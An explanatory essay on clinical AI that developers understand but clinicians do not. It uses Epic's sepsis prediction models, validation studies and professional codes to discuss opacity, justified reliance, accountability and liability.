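# Clinical AI That Its Developer Understands and Its Clinician Does Not: Justified Reliance and Accountability

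## The situation and the people in it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other health professional) a score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Many of these systems now use machine learning, in which a developer fits a statistical model to the records of past patients and the model then estimates something about a new one. Often the developers can explain how the system reaches its output but the clinician who acts on that output cannot. The clinician still has to answer for the decision. This raises the ethical question of whether anyone may rely on advice they cannot explain, and the legal question of who pays when the advice does harm.

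American doctors mostly use AI for reading and paperwork so far. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of physicians said they used it for at least one task in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes those who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey left out nurses, who are often the first to see a hospital's automated alerts.

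### An alert in an emergency department

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* tells the story of Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance crew brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis needs early treatment, and the hospital's protocol called for an immediate large dose of intravenous fluid. The charge nurse, who was directing the work, told Hart to take the woman's vital signs and start the fluid.

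Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and a rush of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to go ahead anyway, because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. (The Nevadan's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) has the doctor's intervention leading to a slow infusion instead.)

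The charge nurse also had a case, because delay in treating sepsis can kill, and the flag might have reflected something in the record that neither nurse had noticed. They could not tell whether it did without knowing what had triggered the flag.

The patient, the clinicians, the developer and the hospital each saw and controlled a different part of the situation. The woman knew how she felt, but a patient that ill has little chance of learning that software has classified her, let alone of objecting. The clinicians could see her and the catheter as well as the screen. They could act or refuse, though refusing meant defying a colleague's instruction. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, because how a patient walks or answers a question is often not recorded.

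The developer of the Nevada alert was not in the room, and the magazine does not name it, but a well-studied product gives an idea of what such a company knows. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, also makes a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version at four US health systems. Epic designed the model and ran the first tests on it, which showed that scores in the first hour of a visit vary too much to be reliable if the result of a complete blood count is not yet back. Epic recommends discarding those scores, but a nurse could hardly guess from the screen that they are unreliable.

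The deploying organisation is the hospital or practice that buys the system, configures it and gives it to clinicians. All four health systems in the study tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. A hospital also needs a threshold, the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set it at 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those settings, a score of 20 would trigger an alert only in Michigan.

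The hospital usually also decides what staff should do when the alert goes off. In the Nevada case, the woman may well have had sepsis. If so, the alert was right, and the danger came from the standard treatment the hospital had attached to it.

### What testing can show

A hospital can find out how often a system is right without understanding how it works. Validation means testing the system's outputs against known outcomes, either in the developer's data or at the site where clinicians will use it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because the system then flags more people with the condition and more people without it.

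In the Michigan analysis, about 4% of patients had sepsis, and the model had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% at a threshold of 14. Out of 1,000 such patients, roughly 41 would have sepsis, and the model would flag 25 of them and miss 16. It would also flag about 163 patients without sepsis, so a nurse answering an alert would find a false alarm about seven times in eight. Answering alerts may still be worthwhile for a disease this dangerous, but an alert is a poor reason to override what the nurse finds on arrival.

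A developer's own results may not hold elsewhere. One common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model will score a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies and found 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which this version, at standard settings, caught only a third of sepsis cases among admitted patients.

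The second version has done better. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 across their four sites. The company's figures were therefore too optimistic for the first version and about right for the second, but a clinician could not have told from the number on the screen which version's figures were accurate.

### Three scenarios

A system is opaque to a particular person when that person cannot know or follow how it reaches its outputs. Smith (2020), in *Clinical AI*, drew on 26 articles, reports and other items about opaque systems in clinical decisions and found three scenarios.

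In Smith's first scenario, the technologist who builds the system understands it, but the clinician who uses it does not. In the second, the clinician also lacks specialist knowledge of the field in which the system gives advice, as when generalist doctors in Mongolia took cancer-treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology. In the third, neither the technologist nor the clinician can understand how the system reaches its outputs.

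Developers sometimes understand a clinical AI system that the clinicians using it do not. Epic's original sepsis model is a fairly clear example. It was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone with the weights can work out which measurements raised a score, but the model was proprietary, so a nurse looking at the score could not.

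Unlike in the situation where nobody understands the system, the developer has an explanation that the clinician lacks. A clinician or hospital can ask the developer to share it, to vouch for the system, or to accept part of the blame, and each request makes sense only because the developer has that knowledge. Smith thinks one could argue that, when the technologist doesn't understand the system either, nobody can be accountable for it before it goes into clinical use.

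The same problem is harder when the clinician lacks specialist knowledge. Hart could see that the treatment was dangerous without knowing how the alert worked, because Hart knew what a dialysis catheter meant. A clinician without that knowledge has no independent way to check the alert.

The problem is also older than the current technology. Smith cites *On the Use of Clinical Psychology Software* (Hartman, 1986) for the scenario in which only the builder understands the system. The article is about programs that psychologists were then running on microcomputers. Hartman worried that such software would trivialise assessment, and that psychologists would use it on patients it did not suit and contribute too little of their own judgement. The article recommended setting guidelines to make programmers and providers more accountable, training clinicians in the limits of AI programs, and deciding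 the legal and ethical status of software compared with that of the psychologist.

Forty years later, much of that list has still not been done. In the American Medical Association survey, 27% of physicians had received no training in AI from any source. In Britain, the Professional Standards Authority (2026), which oversees the bodies that regulate health workers, told an official inquiry that existing liability law was unfit for AI.

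### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People often use "accountability", "responsibility" and "liability" interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion about clinical AI. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask, such as a patient or a regulator. Smith found no agreed definition of accountability in the literature and had to write a similar one. Responsibility means having the duty to act correctly and deserving blame or praise for what follows. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm.

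A darker version of the Nevada case shows how accountability, moral responsibility and legal liability can fall on different parties. Suppose that Hart had obeyed the order, and that the fluid had filled the woman's lungs and killed her. Suppose also that the developer had known that its alert often went off for dialysis patients who did not have sepsis, and had not disclosed this. Hart would be accountable for obeying, so the woman's family and the nursing board could demand an explanation. Hart could point to the flag, the protocol and the order, but could not say why the flag had appeared. Much of the moral responsibility would fall on the developer because it withheld what it knew, though Hart had seen the catheter and would share the blame. A court might make the hospital pay, since employers are commonly liable for the negligence of their staff even when management has done nothing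 wrong.

Opacity damages accountability first. Hart's explanation would leave out how the software contributed, whatever anyone later decided about blame or money. Smith considers that gap serious enough to rule out opaque systems that lack proper validation.

### Who has to answer to a regulator

The clinician, who cannot fully explain the AI's output, is also the person a regulator can call in. Smith compared the professional codes of the UK's General Medical Council, Nursing and Midwifery Council, and Health and Care Professions Council, and found that all three require clinicians to account for their decisions. A clinician who breaches a code faces sanctions, up to losing the right to practise. American clinicians answer to state licensing boards in much the same way.

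Smith found nothing comparable for technologists. The Association for Computing Machinery, the world's largest computing society, has a code of ethics that tells members to avoid harm and to make decision-making accountable and transparent. Its heaviest penalty is expulsion, which doesn't stop a former member from building clinical software. Smith also found little sign that the industry had voluntarily adopted the clinical professions' habits. A representative of the chipmaker Nvidia, giving evidence to a House of Lords committee, could not describe how the company ensured it followed its own ethical principles, saying "as a technologist it is not my core thinking".

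Smith ran the literature searches in February 2018, so the comparison needs checking. Little has changed on the clinicians' side. According to the Professional Standards Authority, ten organisations regulate by law health professionals in the UK and social workers in England.

In October 2023 IST, a British professional body, opened what it describes as the first professional register designed for AI practitioners, but practitioners are not generally required to join such a register. *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report*, from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, recommends compulsory registration for public-sector technology jobs, including those held by contractors. In a YouGov survey of over 2,000 adults for BCS, 82% said that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards.

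The asymmetry therefore still holds for individuals. It is weaker for companies, though Smith's contrast between a regulated profession and an unregulated one can hide the difference. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and can act against a manufacturer whether or not its engineers hold a licence. But its scrutiny may be limited. Many AI products enter the market in the lowest risk class on the manufacturer's own declaration, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade-press account of an official review.

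That review, by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), came out on 10 September 2026, and its proposals would tighten the duties on companies. As HTN reports them, contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out which risk controls each side has promised, and manufacturers who break the law should face fines. The aim is partly to stop frontline staff from carrying the whole burden once a system is in use. The 761 people and organisations who responded to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) also broadly agreed that accountability should not rest with any single person or institution, but they disagreed about whether the clinician, the provider or the manufacturer should be liable when a system causes harm.

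These are recommendations, and the government is to respond to them separately. The proposals HTN describes would apply to manufacturers and healthcare providers, and do not include a licence for individual developers.

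## What the developer knows that the clinician does not

How much a company should answer for its software depends partly on how much more the company knows about it than the clinicians who use it do. Comparing their knowledge means identifying what each cannot understand about the software, and why.

### Opacity depends on the person

Many philosophers now start from the definition of opacity that Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which roughly means everything that bears on whether to believe the result. A sepsis score that is opaque to a nurse can therefore stop being opaque after a good explanation.

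Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its epistemically relevant elements. His main examples were computer simulations, which carry out too many steps too quickly for any group of humans to check them all.

People can disagree about what is relevant under this definition. Humphreys noted that one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to include. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what happens inside it. A clinician probably needs to know that a score depends heavily on heart rate, but probably not which programming language the developer used.

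Some philosophers think Humphreys's definition makes opacity depend too much on the person. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from anyone's limitations. For Beisbart, a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Both views suit systems that nobody understands. But a definition about humans in general cannot capture how the same score can be clear to its designer and obscure to a nurse, so Humphreys's definition fits clinical AI better.

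### Secrecy, training and scale

In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the systems.

Secrecy is the most direct reason developers know things about a model that clinicians do not. If a company keeps a model's weights to itself, even a well-trained clinician cannot know them. Disclosure would fix this, and a hospital can demand it in a contract or a legislature can require it. Another reason is that clinicians lack technical training, which disclosure alone will not fix. A nurse who received the source code of a sepsis model would probably learn nothing from it without some training or a colleague who could explain it, such as a data scientist on the hospital's staff.

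Scale and complexity can make a model opaque to its developer too. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Burrell on the mismatch between mathematical optimisation in a great many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Neither published weights nor a computer science degree would remove this kind of opacity from a large network. A developer can choose a simpler model, fund research into how the network works, or rely on testing instead.

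Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that skilled people can have of a complex system, leaving aside secrecy and lack of training. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run, including the data and the hardware. A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists, for example, knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but discovered coding errors only when they compared the packages' results.

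A developer could provide functional transparency for a simple clinical score by publishing the formula with a short explanation. Few clinicians would gain much from structural transparency, so it makes more sense to let a qualified outsider inspect the code. The developer may know no more than the clinician at the level of run transparency, because the hospital runs the system on its own records. Someone would need a log of each run to find out which measurements went into a particular score.

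Such a log can be important when data are missing. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They had to match each of the model's inputs to an entry in the local records. Where a record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the model received "room air", meaning no extra oxygen. That may usually be a sensible guess, but nobody could tell from the score that a guess had been made.

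### Four things a developer may know

A developer may know how a system turns inputs into an output (its mechanism), which data it learned from, which inputs it uses, how well it performed in tests, and when it tends to fail. Someone can know a lot about the data and the failures without understanding the mechanism, and vice versa.

The physician and computer scientist Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN, an early medical program, in the early 1970s to recommend antibiotics by applying a set of written rules. Its mechanism was unusually easy to inspect. According to *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, a user could ask "Why?" and the program would retrace the calculations behind its answer. But the chain of rules did not show a doctor how often the advice had been right or which infections the rules left out. The doctor still depended on the people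 who had built and tested the program for that information.

A clinician may be able to learn almost everything about a proprietary scorecard except its mechanism. Epic's Deterioration Index estimates which hospital patients are likely to die or need intensive care. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a review found an area under the curve of 0.79 for this index and 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model.

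After RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey introduced the index in 11 hospitals, with automatic alerts to rapid response teams, the odds of death among high-risk patients fell by 18%. A nurse could look up all of this and still not know how much each measurement counts towards a patient's score. The developer does know, and disclosing it would close most of the gap in their knowledge.

An imaging network is harder for everyone to understand. It passes an image through layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result. Creel points out that someone with the weights could trace thousands of these results and work out how the network would classify a new image. That person would still not know why the network got the image right, or how much each neuron contributed.

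The developer of an imaging network should know which hospitals supplied the training images, who labelled them and which patients the tests left out. A radiologist could use that information without knowing anything about the network's neurons. For example, if every training image came from one make of scanner, a hospital with a different make should test the system before trusting it.

Developers of large language models, which generate text and can summarise a patient's history, acknowledge that they do not fully understand them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes on its research pages that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Its interpretability team is trying to find out. In work posted in December 2025, for example, researchers trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about their own internal activity.

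The developer of a language model knows far more about it than a doctor does. The developer chose the training text, ran the tests and can collect error reports from many customers, while the doctor sees only one practice's patients. But when one company builds a medical product on another company's model, the company selling the product may know how well it summarises medical notes but little about the text the underlying model was trained on.

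### A worked sepsis score

Even a very simple system can produce results that a clinician doesn't understand. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, imagine a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, lethargic and slightly confused. An AI triage system classifies her as low risk, so staff prioritize other patients, and several hours later she goes into septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and the system relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. The vendor refuses to disclose how the system weighed its inputs. Ibrahim and Hudson consider this an ethical problem because the clinicians cannot properly explain what happened.

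Ibrahim and Hudson do not give a formula, but an invented one can show how this might happen. Suppose that a developer uses logistic regression, as Epic did for its first sepsis model, with only three measurements:

log-odds = −4 + 0.04 × (heart rate − 80) + 0.8 × (temperature − 37) + 0.5 × (lactate − 1)

Heart rate is in beats per minute, temperature in degrees Celsius, and lactate in millimoles per litre. Lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in severe sepsis. The odds of sepsis are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The software converts the log-odds back into a probability by calculating 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The hospital has set the alert to go off at a risk of 20%.

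The woman has a temperature of 38 and a lactate of 2.4. The table compares her score at a heart rate of 85 with her score at 125, the rate she might have had without the drug.

| | Heart rate 125 | Heart rate 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Heart rate | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Temperature | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Lactate | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Log-odds | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Estimated risk | 33% | 9% |
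| Alert | Yes | No |

The infection is equally serious in both columns. Slowing her heart by 40 beats a minute lowers the log-odds by 1.6, which divides the odds by about five. With her temperature and lactate, the alert would go off only at a heart rate of 108 or more. At a heart rate of 85, her lactate would have to rise above 4.2 to trigger the alert.

The clinician sees only "low risk", but the developer can see why no alert appeared. A heart rate of 125 would have contributed more than half of the increase over the starting value, but a rate of 85 contributes almost nothing. The formula also has no term for beta-blockers, so it cannot distinguish a normal heart rate from one that a drug is holding down.

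The clinician, though, has the woman's medication list and knows that beta-blockers slow the heart. The developer knows how much the score depends on heart rate but knows nothing about this patient. Either could work out what had gone wrong if they had the other's information.

A developer who has the formula may still miss the problem. Someone has to think of beta-blockers, or compare the score's performance in patients who take them and patients who do not. The developer could then add beta-blocker use as an input, or at least warn clinicians that the score tends to be too low in these patients.

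### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's original sepsis model had a readable formula, but outsiders still took years to establish what was wrong with it. Epic released the model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that Epic had studied hundreds of possible variables and chosen 50, including laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and medication orders.

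Epic disputed that the model was secret. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and the inputs on their own systems, and that customers could find accuracy figures and information about training on its customer website. If so, the hospital had access to much of what the developer knew, but a nurse would have had to know that the information existed, get it from an administrator and make sense of 50 variables. Researchers elsewhere could not easily check any of it.

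In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and about 7% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The model did poorly as an alarm. At the hospital's threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of those flagged involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. It also failed to flag 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. The model added little to what clinicians were already doing, as it picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

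Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that their threshold would suit a team that wanted to flag more patients. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases. It could not have improved the figure of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

The definition of sepsis explained much of the disagreement. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had in effect learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh thought Epic's definition was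 not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not accuse the company of getting its analysis wrong. Nobody could have discovered the definition from the formula alone, because it was a fact about the training data.

The first version's inputs caused a related problem because, as Wong and colleagues note, they included antibiotics. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, and the doctor may then get an alert about a patient who is already being treated.

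A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how much the model depended on this kind of information. Researchers analysed the scores of 77,000 hospitalised adults and found an area under the curve of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally".

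The same model could therefore look excellent or nearly useless depending on which hours the tester counted. Epic had the list of inputs, but ward staff were well placed to know what the entries meant. A clinician who read the list might have predicted that the choice of hours would matter, since an antibiotic order often means that somebody already suspects an infection.

The tool could still be useful despite its weak predictions. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, some emergency patients received standard care alone, while staff treating the others could also see Epic's sepsis warning. MetroHealth reported that the warning led to earlier antibiotics and more days alive and out of hospital. The hospital had organised doctors and pharmacists to respond together, so the trial tested that arrangement as well as the model. An alert might speed up treatment even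 when the doctor already suspects sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic cited similar results in response to the 2024 study, including a 44% reduction in the odds of death from sepsis.

Performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the area under the curve in outside studies, and the lowest figure is worse than chance. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and patients had more illnesses at once. A developer with hundreds of hospital customers could have looked for this pattern, which staff at a single hospital could not have seen.

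### What changed in version 2

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. It also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first version (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

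The new model can also be trained on data from each hospital's own patients. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the structure and the inputs, and Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters. The hospital group therefore knew more than Epic about some of the data behind its version, so it is less accurate to describe the developer as the one party with the knowledge for a system like this.

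Version 2's mechanism is harder to follow than version 1's, which was a formula that hospital staff could, in principle, have read. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The effect of a heart rate of 85 can now depend on the patient's other measurements, so nobody can read it off a single weight. Yet version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

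Version 2 also depends less on what clinicians already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Using the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they excluded scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first lactate order. A lactate order may be an earlier sign that a clinician is worried, so the model could still rely partly on clinicians' suspicions.

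A clinician still needs information that the score does not provide. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. They also found that the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions they used, so even a correct accuracy figure means little to someone who does not know which definition was used. False alarms also remain common. Wong and colleagues estimated that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

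According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A nurse who changed jobs could switch versions and still see a score from 0 to 100.

Epic also has a separate model for children, and good results for the adult model do not apply to it. Researchers tested it on 166,943 visits to eight emergency departments in New York, and it detected only 36% of the 189 cases of sepsis, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Among Black children it detected 22%. A doctor treating one child could not discover that difference from the alerts.

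## The argument that clinicians may not rely on outputs they cannot account for

Since clinicians have to answer for acting on systems they cannot see inside, one possible conclusion is that they should not act on such systems at all. The argument for it has three premises:

1. A clinician must be able to account for every clinical decision.
2. Accounting for a decision based on an output requires accounting for the output.
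3. A clinician cannot account for an output that is opaque to them.

If all three are true, a clinician may not rely on an opaque output, however accurate the system is.

Smith's review contains most of this argument, but Smith ruled out clinicians' use of opaque systems only where there was no appropriate process of validation. With proper testing, Smith thought, clinicians might be able to give a reasonable account of using a system they could not follow. This is a large exception, because good test results do not explain any individual output. If such results are enough for a reasonable account, at least one of the argument's premises must be too strong.

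### What clinicians must be able to explain

The General Medical Council regulates doctors in the UK. In *Good medical practice* (2023), which took effect in January 2024, it tells doctors, more as a reassurance than a command, that they can expect to be able to explain and justify what they do if they apply the standards with judgement and act in good faith in patients' interests.

Under the firmer, more specific duties, doctors must be willing to tell patients why they recommend a treatment or leave one out. They must also tell patients about any uncertainty in the diagnosis, and about the benefits, risks and chances of success of each option. A doctor can do all of this without knowing how a blood test or software works.

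Smith read the Nursing and Midwifery Council's 2018 code as requiring nurses to be able to fully explain every aspect of a patient's care, and the Health and Care Professions Council's 2016 standards as requiring clinicians to be able to justify their own decisions. The nursing rule would be the strictest if taken literally, but it can hardly require a nurse to know how an infusion pump works. The nursing regulator is revising its code and, according to Mondaq's *Press Round Up* (2026), planned to consult between September and December 2026 on a draft covering professional accountability and the safe use of AI.

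Clinicians and hospitals have further duties after a patient is harmed. Regulation 20, the statutory duty of candour, requires healthcare providers to tell the patient what happened, apologise and give an account of the known facts. As Ibrahim and Hudson point out, this does not require certainty.

Doctors also have a professional duty of candour, which requires them to be open and honest when things go wrong. The GMC says they "should" explain fully and promptly what has happened. It uses "should" partly for duties that a doctor may be unable to fulfil for reasons outside their control, and a software company's refusal to disclose how its product works would presumably be one such reason.

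The hospital in Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis case could therefore probably meet its legal duty. It could tell the woman that software had rated her low risk, that staff had seen other patients first, and that the vendor would not disclose the reasons for the rating. That would be honest, but she still wouldn't know why the software had got her case wrong. Ibrahim and Hudson think clinicians owe patients the facts of what happened and should also be able to explain how they reached their decisions.

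The first premise is therefore sound if it means that clinicians owe people reasons for their decisions. The codes do not settle how much those reasons must include about the tools the clinicians used.

### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing exactly why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that, in medicine, whether something works should matter more than how. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They identified London as a figurehead for those who put accuracy first.

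London also thinks explanations can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London argues that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simple models is a "lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients in some other way.

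One reply is that the evidence for a drug is public. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still read the trials and see who took part. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen notes that the doctor could then decide against lithium for a patient whose age or ethnicity was barely represented in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that clinicians can compare a patient with a system's training data in the same way. This works only if the developer publishes enough about the data. Epic's first sepsis model had been on the market for about three years before outside researchers published a validation of it.

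The results of drug trials also tend to hold up better in new places than those of AI tests. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that doctors can largely predict how the effects of aspirin or a statin will differ between people, but an AI system may give very different results in different hospitals. He adds that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI.

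These are good reasons to demand better evidence, including evidence from the hospital that will use the system, but they do not show that clinicians need to know the mechanism. London's main point therefore still holds.

However, the comparison with drugs is weak when the developer understands the system. Doctors who prescribed aspirin in 1920 had nobody to ask how it worked. The developer of a simple sepsis score could tell a doctor that the score depends heavily on heart rate, and the doctor could use that fact when treating someone on beta-blockers.

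London's warning about accuracy also has less force in this situation, because a hospital loses no accuracy by obtaining the formula behind an existing score. Blackman and Veerapen argue that requiring explainable systems can never improve on the best possible performance, because it only reduces the number of systems to choose from. That may be a good argument about which systems to build, but here the system already exists.

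Knowing the mechanism can even reveal mistakes that ordinary testing would miss. Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, recounts how Rich Caruana and colleagues developed a model to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The model learned to classify patients with asthma as low risk because they had tended to survive, but they had done so because hospitals gave them intensive care. Testing the model against past outcomes would therefore have counted these low scores as correct. Caruana's team decided against using a neural network because they could not tell what similar problems it might contain.

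London replies that even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is if it had received fuller data about treatment. That is probably true, but somebody first has to notice that the data are missing, as the developers did in this case. The example is a good reason for someone to understand a system before hospitals use it, though that person need not be the clinician.

### Laboratory tests, guidelines and human judgement

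Laboratory tests are a closer comparison than drugs, because somebody understands how they work. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system they helped develop and introduce at Duke University's hospital. A nurse monitors patients' risk on an iPad and phones the emergency doctor about those at high risk. The doctor then decides whether to treat them for sepsis.

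The Duke team gave interpretability a low priority, partly because doctors do not fully understand sepsis or agree on its definition. It instead tried to earn clinicians' trust through careful documentation and testing at the hospital. Sendak and colleagues point out that most doctors use blood results without much idea of how the laboratory produces them. The doctors know about a test's sensitivity and specificity, and count on regulation to keep it reliable.

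A clinician can therefore properly use a result that only a specialist could explain. But laboratory medicine has safeguards that clinical AI often lacks. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that regulation of machine learning in healthcare was still at an early stage, so hospitals had to do much of the work themselves. A doctor puzzled by a blood result can also phone the laboratory. The GMC requires pathologists who are UK-registered doctors to be accessible, when on duty, to colleagues seeking information or advice, whereas software engineers have no equivalent professional duty.

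Other writers compare AI to MRI, which most doctors cannot explain either. Blackman and Veerapen reject that comparison because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They prefer to compare AI with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet clinicians use them routinely and may depart from them. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that guidelines are effectively black boxes too.

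This goes too far. Even if the evidence behind a guideline is weak, a doctor can read it and see which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. A doctor who reads that patients with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure need fluid can ask whether the writers considered patients on dialysis. A proprietary score may have much better evidence behind it and still not allow anyone to ask that kind of question.

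Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque AI with idiopathic illness (illness without a known cause) and with diagnosis by exclusion. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. But a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list the conditions that the tests ruled out, and so knows the reasons for the diagnosis even if the cause of the illness is unknown.

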